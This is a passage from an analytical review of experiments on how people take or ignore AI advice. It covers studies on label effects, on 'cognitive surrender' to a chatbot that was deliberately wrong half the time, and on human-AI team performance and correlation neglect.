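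The extra weight appears to have helped. Students with ChatGPT's advice improved from 70.3% to 73.4%, and those with other students' advice improved from 71.3% to 72.7%. Fu and Hanaki credit the quality of ChatGPT's advice, but it was only 0.2 points better on average, so some of the difference probably came from the students' willingness to use it.

In 2025 the researchers ran more sessions with 133 new students, who gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.505, advice from earlier students 0.322, and advice from university linguists 0.551. The linguists' estimates scored only 69.2%, less than ChatGPT's. The linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate, so this is a poor test of their ability, but the students did not know that. They seem to have given the linguists the most weight because of their title. Fu and Hanaki suspect that the lower weight on ChatGPT in 2025 reflects changing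 beliefs about how well AI detects AI-written text. The later students also used ChatGPT more often in daily life, and familiarity may have made them less enthusiastic about it, but the two groups could have differed in other ways.

The Osaka students saw estimates that came from different sources, so the label was not the only difference between them. To isolate the label's effect, researchers have to put different labels on the same kind of advice. Pearson, Dror and colleagues did this in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), where 295 people online judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from AI or from humans. The researchers had made up the predictions, and exactly half were right.

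The label made no significant difference. On average, people agreed with the prediction on 48.4 of the 80 faces when it was labelled as coming from AI and on 46.9 when it was labelled as coming from humans, and their accuracy was about the same. People with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones, but only when they were told the guidance came from AI. So the label may affect some people more than others.

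Pearson and colleagues also conclude, too generously, that participants used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with it on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and only 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Someone who ignored the guidance and got 67% of the faces right, the unaided rate the researchers use for comparison, would agree with about 27 of the right predictions and 13 of the wrong ones by coincidence. The guidance therefore added three or four agreements when it was right and about four when it was wrong. This suggests that it influenced participants slightly, but they showed no sign of knowing when to follow it.

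Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested whether labelling advice as coming from an AI changes how people respond to it in a military setting. They had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from an AI or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The AI label did not significantly change how often people in either group switched their answers. However, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

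In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time. For the public, the figures were 9.0% and 45.1%. Both groups appear to have often neglected good advice, but the number of trials suggests that Kahn and colleagues divided by all the easier AI trials, including those where the advice agreed with a correct first answer and there was nothing to reject.

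About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have had correct advice, and in 229 of these the cadets did not switch to it. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, only about 59 of the 258 needed correcting, and the cadets corrected 29. In the other 258 trials, about 199 first answers would have been right, and the cadets switched from 20 of these to wrong advice. On these assumptions, they rejected about half of the corrections they needed and accepted about a tenth of the harmful ones. The true figures could be quite different, because the real trials had a time limit. Still, their reluctance to switch fits egocentric discounting better than algorithm aversion, since they were no more willing to switch for a human analyst.

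So the AI label no longer seems to make people generally less willing to take advice on questions with a right answer. It may make them more willing than if the advice came from ordinary people, though not than if it came from experts. In other settings, the label can put people off. Irlenbusch describes a field experiment on a truck-sharing platform in which drivers' response rates fell by 11% when a voice chatbot announced that it was an AI. In another experiment, listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human music until they learned its origin. The drivers and listeners were not judging whether an answer was correct, and a listener may care who made a song even if nobody minds who identified an aircraft.

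### The broken leg

People who think ignoring good advice is the main problem favour limiting human overrides, either by letting the rule decide or by allowing people to change its output only within narrow bounds. Irlenbusch, who used an AI tool to help search and summarise the literature, describes several studies that support this. In a test of ways to screen teachers in Ghana, full automation did better than human evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and went back to their own ways of grading. In another study, managers overrode algorithmic recommendations because of their prior beliefs or conflicts of interest, and their predictions got worse. Managers hiring staff also delegated too little to an algorithm because they overestimated their own skill. Explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants did not change their minds, but feedback on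 their own errors did.

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. *Paul E. Meehl*, a biographical article, explains it with a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. A psychologist who knows that the person has just broken a leg, which the formula does not take into account, can confidently overrule it. Meehl accepted this but thought that mental health professionals rarely have such clear information. They usually have only impressions, which are seldom four or nine times likelier to prompt an objection when the formula is wrong than when it is right.

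How often people know something decisive depends on the job, and Meehl's answer was about psychologists. Irlenbusch also cites a 2026 study by Wang and others in which people improved loan evaluations by correcting bad algorithmic recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information and could question the advice. A complete ban on overrides would have prevented those corrections. A narrower policy would let people override a rule when they can point to a fact it did not use, and would require a record of how those decisions turned out.

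The case for deference also assumes that somebody has tested the rule on the task and found it more accurate than the person. Meehl's formulas could meet that condition, but a general chatbot often can't, because users ask it all kinds of questions on which nobody has tested it. A chatbot is also less consistent than a formula. Fu and Hanaki gave ChatGPT each article 24 times, collected 24 separate responses, and drew the advice at random from them.

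Decisive information is also much easier to get in some of the cases that have caused alarm. A parole board cannot look up whether someone will reoffend, but a lawyer can search for a quotation and find that it doesn't exist. That evidence is as conclusive as the broken leg in Meehl's example, and his argument gives no reason to discourage people from overriding an aid because of it.

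## Do people catch wrong AI answers when they have reason to try?

If people miss a chatbot's errors because they are unwilling to check its answers, paying them for right answers should lead them to catch more, but it should not help people who can't see what is wrong. People who trust the chatbot too much should improve mainly when they learn that it makes mistakes.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

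Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles in the style of Frederick's test, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot beside the puzzle, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o with hidden instructions. When asked about the current puzzle, it gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. It worked normally on any other subject.

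In the first study, 359 people took part in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Gave its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

When the chatbot was wrong, people who had it did worse than those who didn't. People with the chatbot also reported higher overall confidence, 77% compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence was not significantly lower among those who had seen more wrong answers.

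Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but still direct the work. Shaw explained the word "surrender" in a call with subscribers (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”*, 2026). He said that participants needed only a "little bit of verification" to find out whether the chatbot was right, and that they mostly didn't do it.

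### How much of this was surrender

The 79.8% figure may overstate blind trust, because the chatbot's wrong answer was also the one that most people think of first. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents for the ball before the chatbot gave the same answer counts as following it, even though the chatbot changed nothing. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for an answer before they consulted the chatbot, so they cannot separate these people from those who gave up a right answer.

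Comparison with the group without a chatbot gives a rough estimate of how many right answers people lost by following wrong advice. Out of every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on about 53. They gave its answer on 42 and rejected it on 11. If rejections turned out as they did across all three of Shaw and Nave's studies, about 8 of those 11 led to the right answer. Access to the chatbot lowered the total score by about 14 points, so on their own people would have solved about 22 of the 53 and got the other 31 wrong. The wrong advice therefore led them to miss 14 of the 22 puzzles they would have solved, or nearly two-thirds.

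This assumes that the chatbot didn't affect how well people did on puzzles where they didn't consult it. The second study supports the assumption, because people who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people working on a puzzle without one.

Losing two-thirds of the right answers is serious, and it is better evidence of cognitive underuse than most puzzle experiments provide, since the comparison group shows that many of these people could have found the answer. But "surrender" describes a state of mind, which a final answer doesn't reveal. Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, even if that person worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. They count a case as offloading whenever someone rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle. Across the three studies, 73.2% of cases were surrender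 and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

Participants also chose when to ask, and they probably asked more often when they were stuck. By the estimate above, they would have solved about 42% of the puzzles they asked about without help, compared with 50% of the others. Asking for help with a puzzle you expect to fail is reasonable, and on average it helped, even though the chatbot's answers were wrong as often as they were right. People with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, five points more than people without it.

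They gained because a right answer raised the score by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by only 14. If people had behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, they would have scored higher with it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Nave accepted in the call that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right, and according to the paper, deferring to a statistically superior system may even be the best policy.

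But participants would have gained much more, solving about 73% of the puzzles, if they had consulted the chatbot every time, kept all of their own right answers and accepted all of its right ones. Their confidence also exceeded their accuracy, by about 20 points among people without the chatbot and about 26 points among people with it.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In a second study, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest as long as they liked. Everyone had access to the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle. On that puzzle, the time limit cut the share of right answers from 46.9% to 32.6%.

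People under time pressure consulted the chatbot slightly less often than people with unlimited time, on 49.9% of puzzles compared with 53.9%. A deadline should have the opposite effect if people use a chatbot to save effort. The difference may be partly because typing a question uses up several of the 30 seconds allowed. The two groups followed the chatbot's wrong answers about equally often, at 72.3% with the time limit and 74.6% without it.

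Hurried people were less able to replace a wrong answer once they had rejected it. In Shaw and Nave's pooled figures, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 points less than usual. In another 13.8%, they rejected it but got the puzzle wrong, about 8 points more than usual. Some of these people may just have run out of time, since the researchers counted a missed deadline as an error. The others were suspicious enough to reject the chatbot's answer, contrary to the miser view, but didn't have enough time to work out the right one.

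Shaw and Nave conclude that a chatbot can protect people from the effects of time pressure when it is right. They cite people who used the chatbot at least twice, who solved 71.3% of the puzzles under time pressure when it was right, compared with 34.0% for people who used it once or never. But participants chose how often to use it. Across all participants, having a right answer available raised scores but did not reduce the effect of time pressure, which lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on puzzles without the chatbot and on puzzles where the chatbot was right.

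### Pay and feedback together

The third study is the most directly relevant to motivation. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online and gave some of them 20 cents for each right answer, along with an entry into a $20 lottery. This group was also told after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The others received no pay for accuracy and no feedback.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
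|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved puzzles where the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved puzzles where the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

(The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.)

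People rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and followed right answers slightly more often. General suspicion of the chatbot would have made them reject more right answers too, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can therefore catch at least some of these errors.

Because the same people got both pay and feedback, there is no way to tell which one worked. Pay may have made people try harder. Feedback may have taught them that the chatbot was unreliable, or that the obvious answer to this sort of puzzle is usually wrong. People also improved by 22 points on the puzzle that came without a chatbot. Distrust of the chatbot cannot explain that gain, so at least part of the effect came from people solving puzzles better. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs five cents has a good reason to reject a chatbot's answer of 10 cents.

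Feedback probably caused much of this gain. In Nairobi, a much larger bonus without feedback added only about 10 points on similar puzzles. The comparison is loose because the Nairobi students already had a small bonus, while Shaw and Nave's control group had none.

Shaw and Nave use the study to argue that people did more than rely on a tool they believed was accurate. If people deferred mainly because they believed it was accurate, feedback should have weakened the habit, yet people with pay and feedback still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they consulted. But the experiment may have been too short for feedback to have this effect. Each participant had the chatbot for six puzzles. Someone who consulted it on three of them would have seen one or two wrong answers, and might not have seen the first until near the end.

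The remaining harm was large. People with pay and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles without a chatbot but 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of about 19 points. The loss was about 12 points for people with neither. The larger loss could be chance, since everyone did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it might be real, because people who can solve more puzzles have more right answers to lose. People with pay and feedback also had less to gain from the chatbot. They averaged 63.3% with it, almost the same as without it.

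### Giving up "I don't know"

Trying harder may solve a puzzle, but a person who doesn't know a fact and cannot look it up can only guess, follow advice or admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on that choice with 3,132 people.

The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so that their chatbot, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always invent an answer. Participants could always decline to answer.

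In the first experiment, people withheld an answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask the chatbot. The live chatbot had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers showed recorded wrong answers instead in a second experiment, Study 1b. There, people withheld an answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it.

Studies 2 to 4 added financial incentives but gave no feedback. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In Study 3 the researchers repeated these terms on every question, and in Study 4 they also displayed the AI's answer automatically.

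| Study | Money at stake | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When AI was available, putting money at stake raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points. People also asked for advice somewhat less often, on 4.5 of six questions in Study 3 compared with 5.3. But they still got far fewer answers right than people without AI. Study 4 also addresses the doubt that, in Shaw and Nave's results, the people who chose to ask for advice may have been those who would have answered wrongly anyway. Everyone in Study 4 saw the advice, and the share of right answers still fell from 27% to 7% when no money was at stake.

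Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from the effect of money that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". Their results don't fully support this, because most of the gap remained despite the reward, and they did not test whether a larger reward would have closed it.

The confidence ratings suggest instead that participants with AI answered too often because they believed it. In Study 2, average confidence without AI was 29.6 out of 100 when no money was at stake and 37.7 when it was. With AI, the averages were 75.9 and 73.5. The payment rule makes answering worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right, so people with a confidence of about 74 should answer, and nearly all of them did. Under the rule as stated, the paid participants with AI in Study 3 would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions. Those without AI would have lost about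 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

How unreasonable that belief was depends on what participants knew. The researchers argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the questions had been picked to make the chatbot fail. Most had presumably used chatbots that get common questions right, so they had little reason to expect six wrong answers in a row. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the Italian comedy question wrong but were often right on the others. The researchers accept that nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

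The fall in right answers may overstate how many people abandoned something they knew, because some of the lost right answers may have been lucky guesses. The researchers scored generously, accepting "a car" for the vehicle and green, brown or blue for the colour of a cartoon turtle. A guess of "a car" would therefore be marked right, but the chatbot's "Fiat 500" would be marked wrong.

### Errors that more effort would not catch

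In both of these experiments, people had little to check the advice against. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) put the evidence on the same screen as the answer. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

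Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they called a figure wrong. This made objecting more work than agreeing, and they objected less often than participants who only had to tick a box. They missed more errors, as the miser view predicts, but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the tick-box group, and a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics showed no difference. The extra step seems to have discouraged mistaken objections as well as correct ones, perhaps because people who had to find the right value sometimes found that the AI had already given it.

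Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. They offered half the participants an extra £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had an expected value of about 7.5 pence for an average participant, on top of a £1.95 fee, so it was a weak test of motivation. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although a summary of those rules was on every screen. Random guessing would have caught about 50%, since the question was yes-or-no. Only 21% of people accepted the AI's figure on another table, which was correct but looked wrong to anyone who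 did not know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

Those two results are hard to blame on laziness or excessive trust. The same people caught a mistyped digit four times in five, so they had presumably looked at the table, and most of them rejected the AI's correct answer on the electricity question. They accepted a wrong answer and rejected a correct one because they lacked the knowledge to judge the figure.

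### Five out of ten

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a task well within their ability, which was to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. A list beside the exercise labelled each of the five answers right or wrong. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

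When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After statistical adjustment, the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's average gap. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

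Accepting the harsh mark unchanged would have left a gap of 3 points, so teachers corrected roughly half the error whichever label they saw. Most of the error they missed under the AI label was also missed when they thought a colleague had made the mistake. The AI label led them to miss somewhat more, and only in one direction.

Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence but don't give a lenient AI the same credit. The paper supports this with teachers' ratings of the AI. Goulas and colleagues calculate that its perceived ability and responsibility account for more than half of the label's effect on harsh marks. But teachers rated the AI well below a human colleague in both the harsh and the lenient versions, so it is hard to see how a high opinion of the AI could have produced the asymmetry. They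 also gave the ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying the mark. The evidence for the asymmetry itself is stronger than the evidence for the explanation because it comes from random assignment.

The teachers were not paid for accuracy. The researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, whatever marks the teacher chose. The task needed only counting, but Monash Business School reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to correct a harsh AI mark.

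### What the four positions can claim

In support of the miser view, some people can catch errors but don't until they have a reason to try. People rejected wrong answers more than twice as often when they received pay and feedback, and they objected less when objecting took more work. Across Shaw and Nave's studies, people who enjoy thinking were also less likely to follow a wrong answer. With each one-standard-deviation increase in scores on a questionnaire about enjoyment of thinking, the odds of following a wrong answer, rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, were about half as high.

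But trust and ability were more strongly linked to the outcome. A similar step up in trust in AI multiplied those odds by more than four, and a step up on a short intelligence test cut them by almost two-thirds. People answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their trust may partly reflect how much they had just relied on the chatbot. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying attitudes to AI a week beforehand, though fewer than half of their participants had taken that survey. People who viewed AI more favourably still missed more errors.

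In Shaw and Nave's third study, people rated how sure they were of each answer, and they were equally sure whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. This is harder to explain if relying on the chatbot is a sensible way to save effort, because people need some doubt about the wrong answers to decide which ones to check. Other results fit that view better. People who consulted the chatbot in the first study solved puzzles they would otherwise have failed, and the film participants acted consistently with their confidence, though it was misplaced.

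These experiments give little support to the idea that people stop checking AI answers after a long run of correct ones, mainly because none of the experiments includes such a run. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time from the start, and Marcoccia's was nearly always wrong. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI figures all correct for some people and all wrong for others, and found no meaningful effect on how people handled the next seven. People may already have trusted AI from using it elsewhere. They may also not have noticed that the first three figures were wrong, since nobody told them.

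Even Shaw and Nave's results offer some evidence that people neglect good advice. In the first study, people failed 29% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had the right answer. At most 4 of those 29 percentage points came from people who consulted the chatbot and rejected its answer, and the rest came from people who never consulted it. Not asking is hardly a fault when the chatbot is right half the time, but with a more accurate chatbot, the same habit would make people miss more correct answers.

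Experts may also behave differently from people doing puzzles online. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's information as independent of their own. If both come partly from the same scan, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight overall and still be too reassured when it agrees.

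## Is the larger error too much reliance or too little?

In the hundred invented cases, the person accepted 7 wrong corrections and refused 4 right ones, which suggests that they should follow the aid less. But they would have got one more answer right by following it every time, which suggests that they should follow it more.

Real experiments produce the same contradiction. Guo and colleagues point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that when a human-AI team beats the person alone but not the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who count the mistakes in such experiments found that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice.

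Both counts depend on hindsight. Accepting 7 wrong corrections was a poor performance only if the person could have recognised them.

### The best anyone could have done

Guo and colleagues compare the person with an imaginary decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often each clue goes with a right answer, and always picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right. Even this decision-maker makes mistakes, because the clues are imperfect. The person's loss is the difference between the decision-maker's score and their own.

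To find out where the loss comes from, the researchers ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if it had to follow the aid exactly as often as the person does. The resulting drop in its performance is the loss from relying on the aid at the wrong overall rate. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following the aid in the wrong cases.

In the hundred cases, the person and the aid disagreed 30 times, and the person followed the aid in 23 of them. Suppose that nothing on the screen distinguished one disagreement from another, so the person had only a hunch to go on. The person kept their own answer in the other 7 cases, but the aid was right in 4 of those. The ideal decision-maker would ignore the hunches, follow the aid every time and get 80 of the hundred cases right. By this standard, the person relied on the aid too little.

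Now suppose that 8 of the 30 disagreements came with a visible sign of trouble, such as a source that didn't match the aid's answer, and that hunches gave no further information. The aid was right in 2 of those 8 cases and in 18 of the other 22. The ideal decision-maker would follow the aid in the 22 and reject its answer in the 8, and would get 84 right in total. If it had to follow the aid 23 times, as the person did, it would have to accept the aid's answer in one of the 8, and its average would fall to 83.5.

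| | Only a hunch to go on | Visible sign in 8 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always following the aid | 80 | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 80 | 84 |
| How often the ideal follows the aid | 30 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Ideal, made to follow it 23 times | 79 | 83.5 |
| This person | 79 | 79 |
| Lost through the wrong overall rate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lost through choosing the wrong cases | 0 | 4.5 |

The person does the same thing in both columns but under-relies in one and slightly over-relies in the other. The stakes can also turn under-reliance into over-reliance. If an error the aid introduces does three times the harm of one it removes, the ideal decision-maker with only a hunch to go on would never follow the aid, so following it 23 times would be far too often.

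Guo and colleagues applied this method to a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered law school entrance test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suggested that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more, so general advice to trust the AI less would have hardly helped.

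It is hard to work out how much the ideal decision-maker could have known, because nearly every question in such a test is unique and nobody can count how often a particular clue went with a right answer. For their main results, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the outcomes of the experiment itself. This makes the ideal too good and can exaggerate how badly people chose. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together instead.

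The method also assumes that the final answer must be one of the two initial answers. But in the trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor their AI teammates had it at first.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of evidence on human-AI teams. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper converts the 370 results from these experiments to standard deviations so that they can be compared. On this scale, a difference of +0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than roughly 74% of people without it.

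| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

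AI usually helped people, but on average the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Part of this shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because taking the higher of two uncertain scores slightly overestimates how well the better one performs. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54.

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of answers, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, so the average gain on those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can leave to AI. A writer can also keep one good paragraph and discard the rest. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the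 AI each produced a complete answer, and the person had to choose between them.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show why it matters whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI did alone.

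If the person's errors were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The potential gain over the better partner was therefore similar in both tasks, at about 14 or 15 percentage points. But people were right on only 55% of the reviews, barely better than chance, so even when they were right and the AI was wrong, they had no good reason to keep their own answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of a different hotel-review experiment fits this, because even their ideal decision-maker gained little from the human answers.

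Most of the AI systems in these experiments were not generative, so the results might be out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But the newer evidence does not show steady improvement. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to find studies and extract their results, covers generative AI and almost entirely different experiments. It again found that people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better partner alone. Creative work still looks more promising. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found that people and generative AI performed about equally well on average and that working together brought small but consistent gains.

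The experiments may also have given people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and others reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). According to a German news report, *Max-Planck-Institut*, only 10 of the 74 publications gave participants feedback on their decisions. In studies that offered both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, teams tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone. But none of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so the difference could have another cause.

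### When the second opinion repeats the first

Measures of reliance usually focus on cases where the person and the aid disagree. But the aid made 20 errors in the hundred cases, and in ten of them the person had already made the same error. Because the aid's answer matched their own, the person had no reason to look again.

The person and the aid agreed in 70 of 100 cases and were right in 60 of those, or 86%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in only 6 cases (30% of 20%) and both right in 56, so their agreement would have been right 90% of the time. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they tend to make the same mistakes.

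Someone who combines two judgements can count the same evidence twice if both draw on it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes account of a key test result. She counts the result once when she reads it and again when she weighs the recommendation. Economists call this correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of information as independent when they partly share a source.

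The size of the mistake depends on how much evidence the two judges share. Suppose a radiologist and an equally capable AI each start from even odds, look at an X-ray, and put the chance of a fracture at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they used entirely different evidence, she can multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, a 94% chance. If they used exactly the same evidence, the AI's agreement adds nothing and the chance is still 80%.

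Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out the cases in between. They write λ for the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For two equally capable judges, their result comes to

combined odds = (her odds × the AI's odds)^(1/(1 + λ)).

With λ at one half, the odds of a fracture fall from 16 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1, a probability of 86%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap thinks she has a 1 in 17 chance of being wrong, when the chance is about 1 in 7.

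The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made both errors, sometimes giving the AI too much weight and sometimes too little. Amin and colleagues say that AI predictions made diagnoses worse in some conditions.

Two opposite mistakes can roughly cancel out when a person and an AI agree, but still lead to the wrong conclusion when they disagree. If the radiologist in the example ignores the overlap but also gives the AI only half weight, she takes the square root of its odds. When it agrees with her, she multiplies 4 by 2 and gets 8 to 1, or 89%, which is close to the correct 86%. If the AI instead puts the chance of a fracture at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, she multiplies 4 by a third and gets 4 to 3, or 57%. She diagnoses a fracture, although the correct combined chance is only about 37%.

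Correlation neglect by itself rarely leads to a wrong yes-or-no answer in this model. If the person and the AI are equally capable, counting their shared evidence twice makes the person more confident without changing her conclusion. The added confidence could still do harm, for instance if she then decides against another scan. Double counting lowers accuracy when the AI is weaker than she is and most of its evidence is evidence she already has. Even then, the formulas of Kong and colleagues imply that someone who is right 80% of the time alone, and who gives the AI's evidence full weight, would lose at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

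The WebWire press release *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* says that a team with heavy overlap and strong neglect will do worse than either partner alone. In the paper's own model, though, a team whose human member ignores the overlap completely can do worse than the better partner but never worse than both.

In the trivia tournament, each team had two AI teammates. *AI, Take the Wheel* puts under-reliance at 64.5% when one of them agreed with the team's wrong answer, and attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour support for what one already believes. That may be too harsh. If the other AI has the right answer and the two are about equally reliable, their advice roughly cancels out, and a team with some confidence in its own answer has a fair reason to keep it. The bias would be clearer if teams also kept their answer when the AI that disagreed had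 a much better record.

### Which error costs more

The most direct recent evidence that people can rely too little comes from Kong and colleagues. They reanalysed data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a response from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller 2024 model from Meta. Their overall accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers shown GPT-4o's responses reached 85.1%, but the model alone would have scored 88.4%. Those shown Llama's reached 79.5%, about the same as the model's own 78.7%.

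The researchers estimate that workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. This probably overstates the workers' distrust, because the calculation measures the AI's evidence by how often it got the same question right in up to 50 attempts. The workers saw only one response, so they had no way of knowing that rate.

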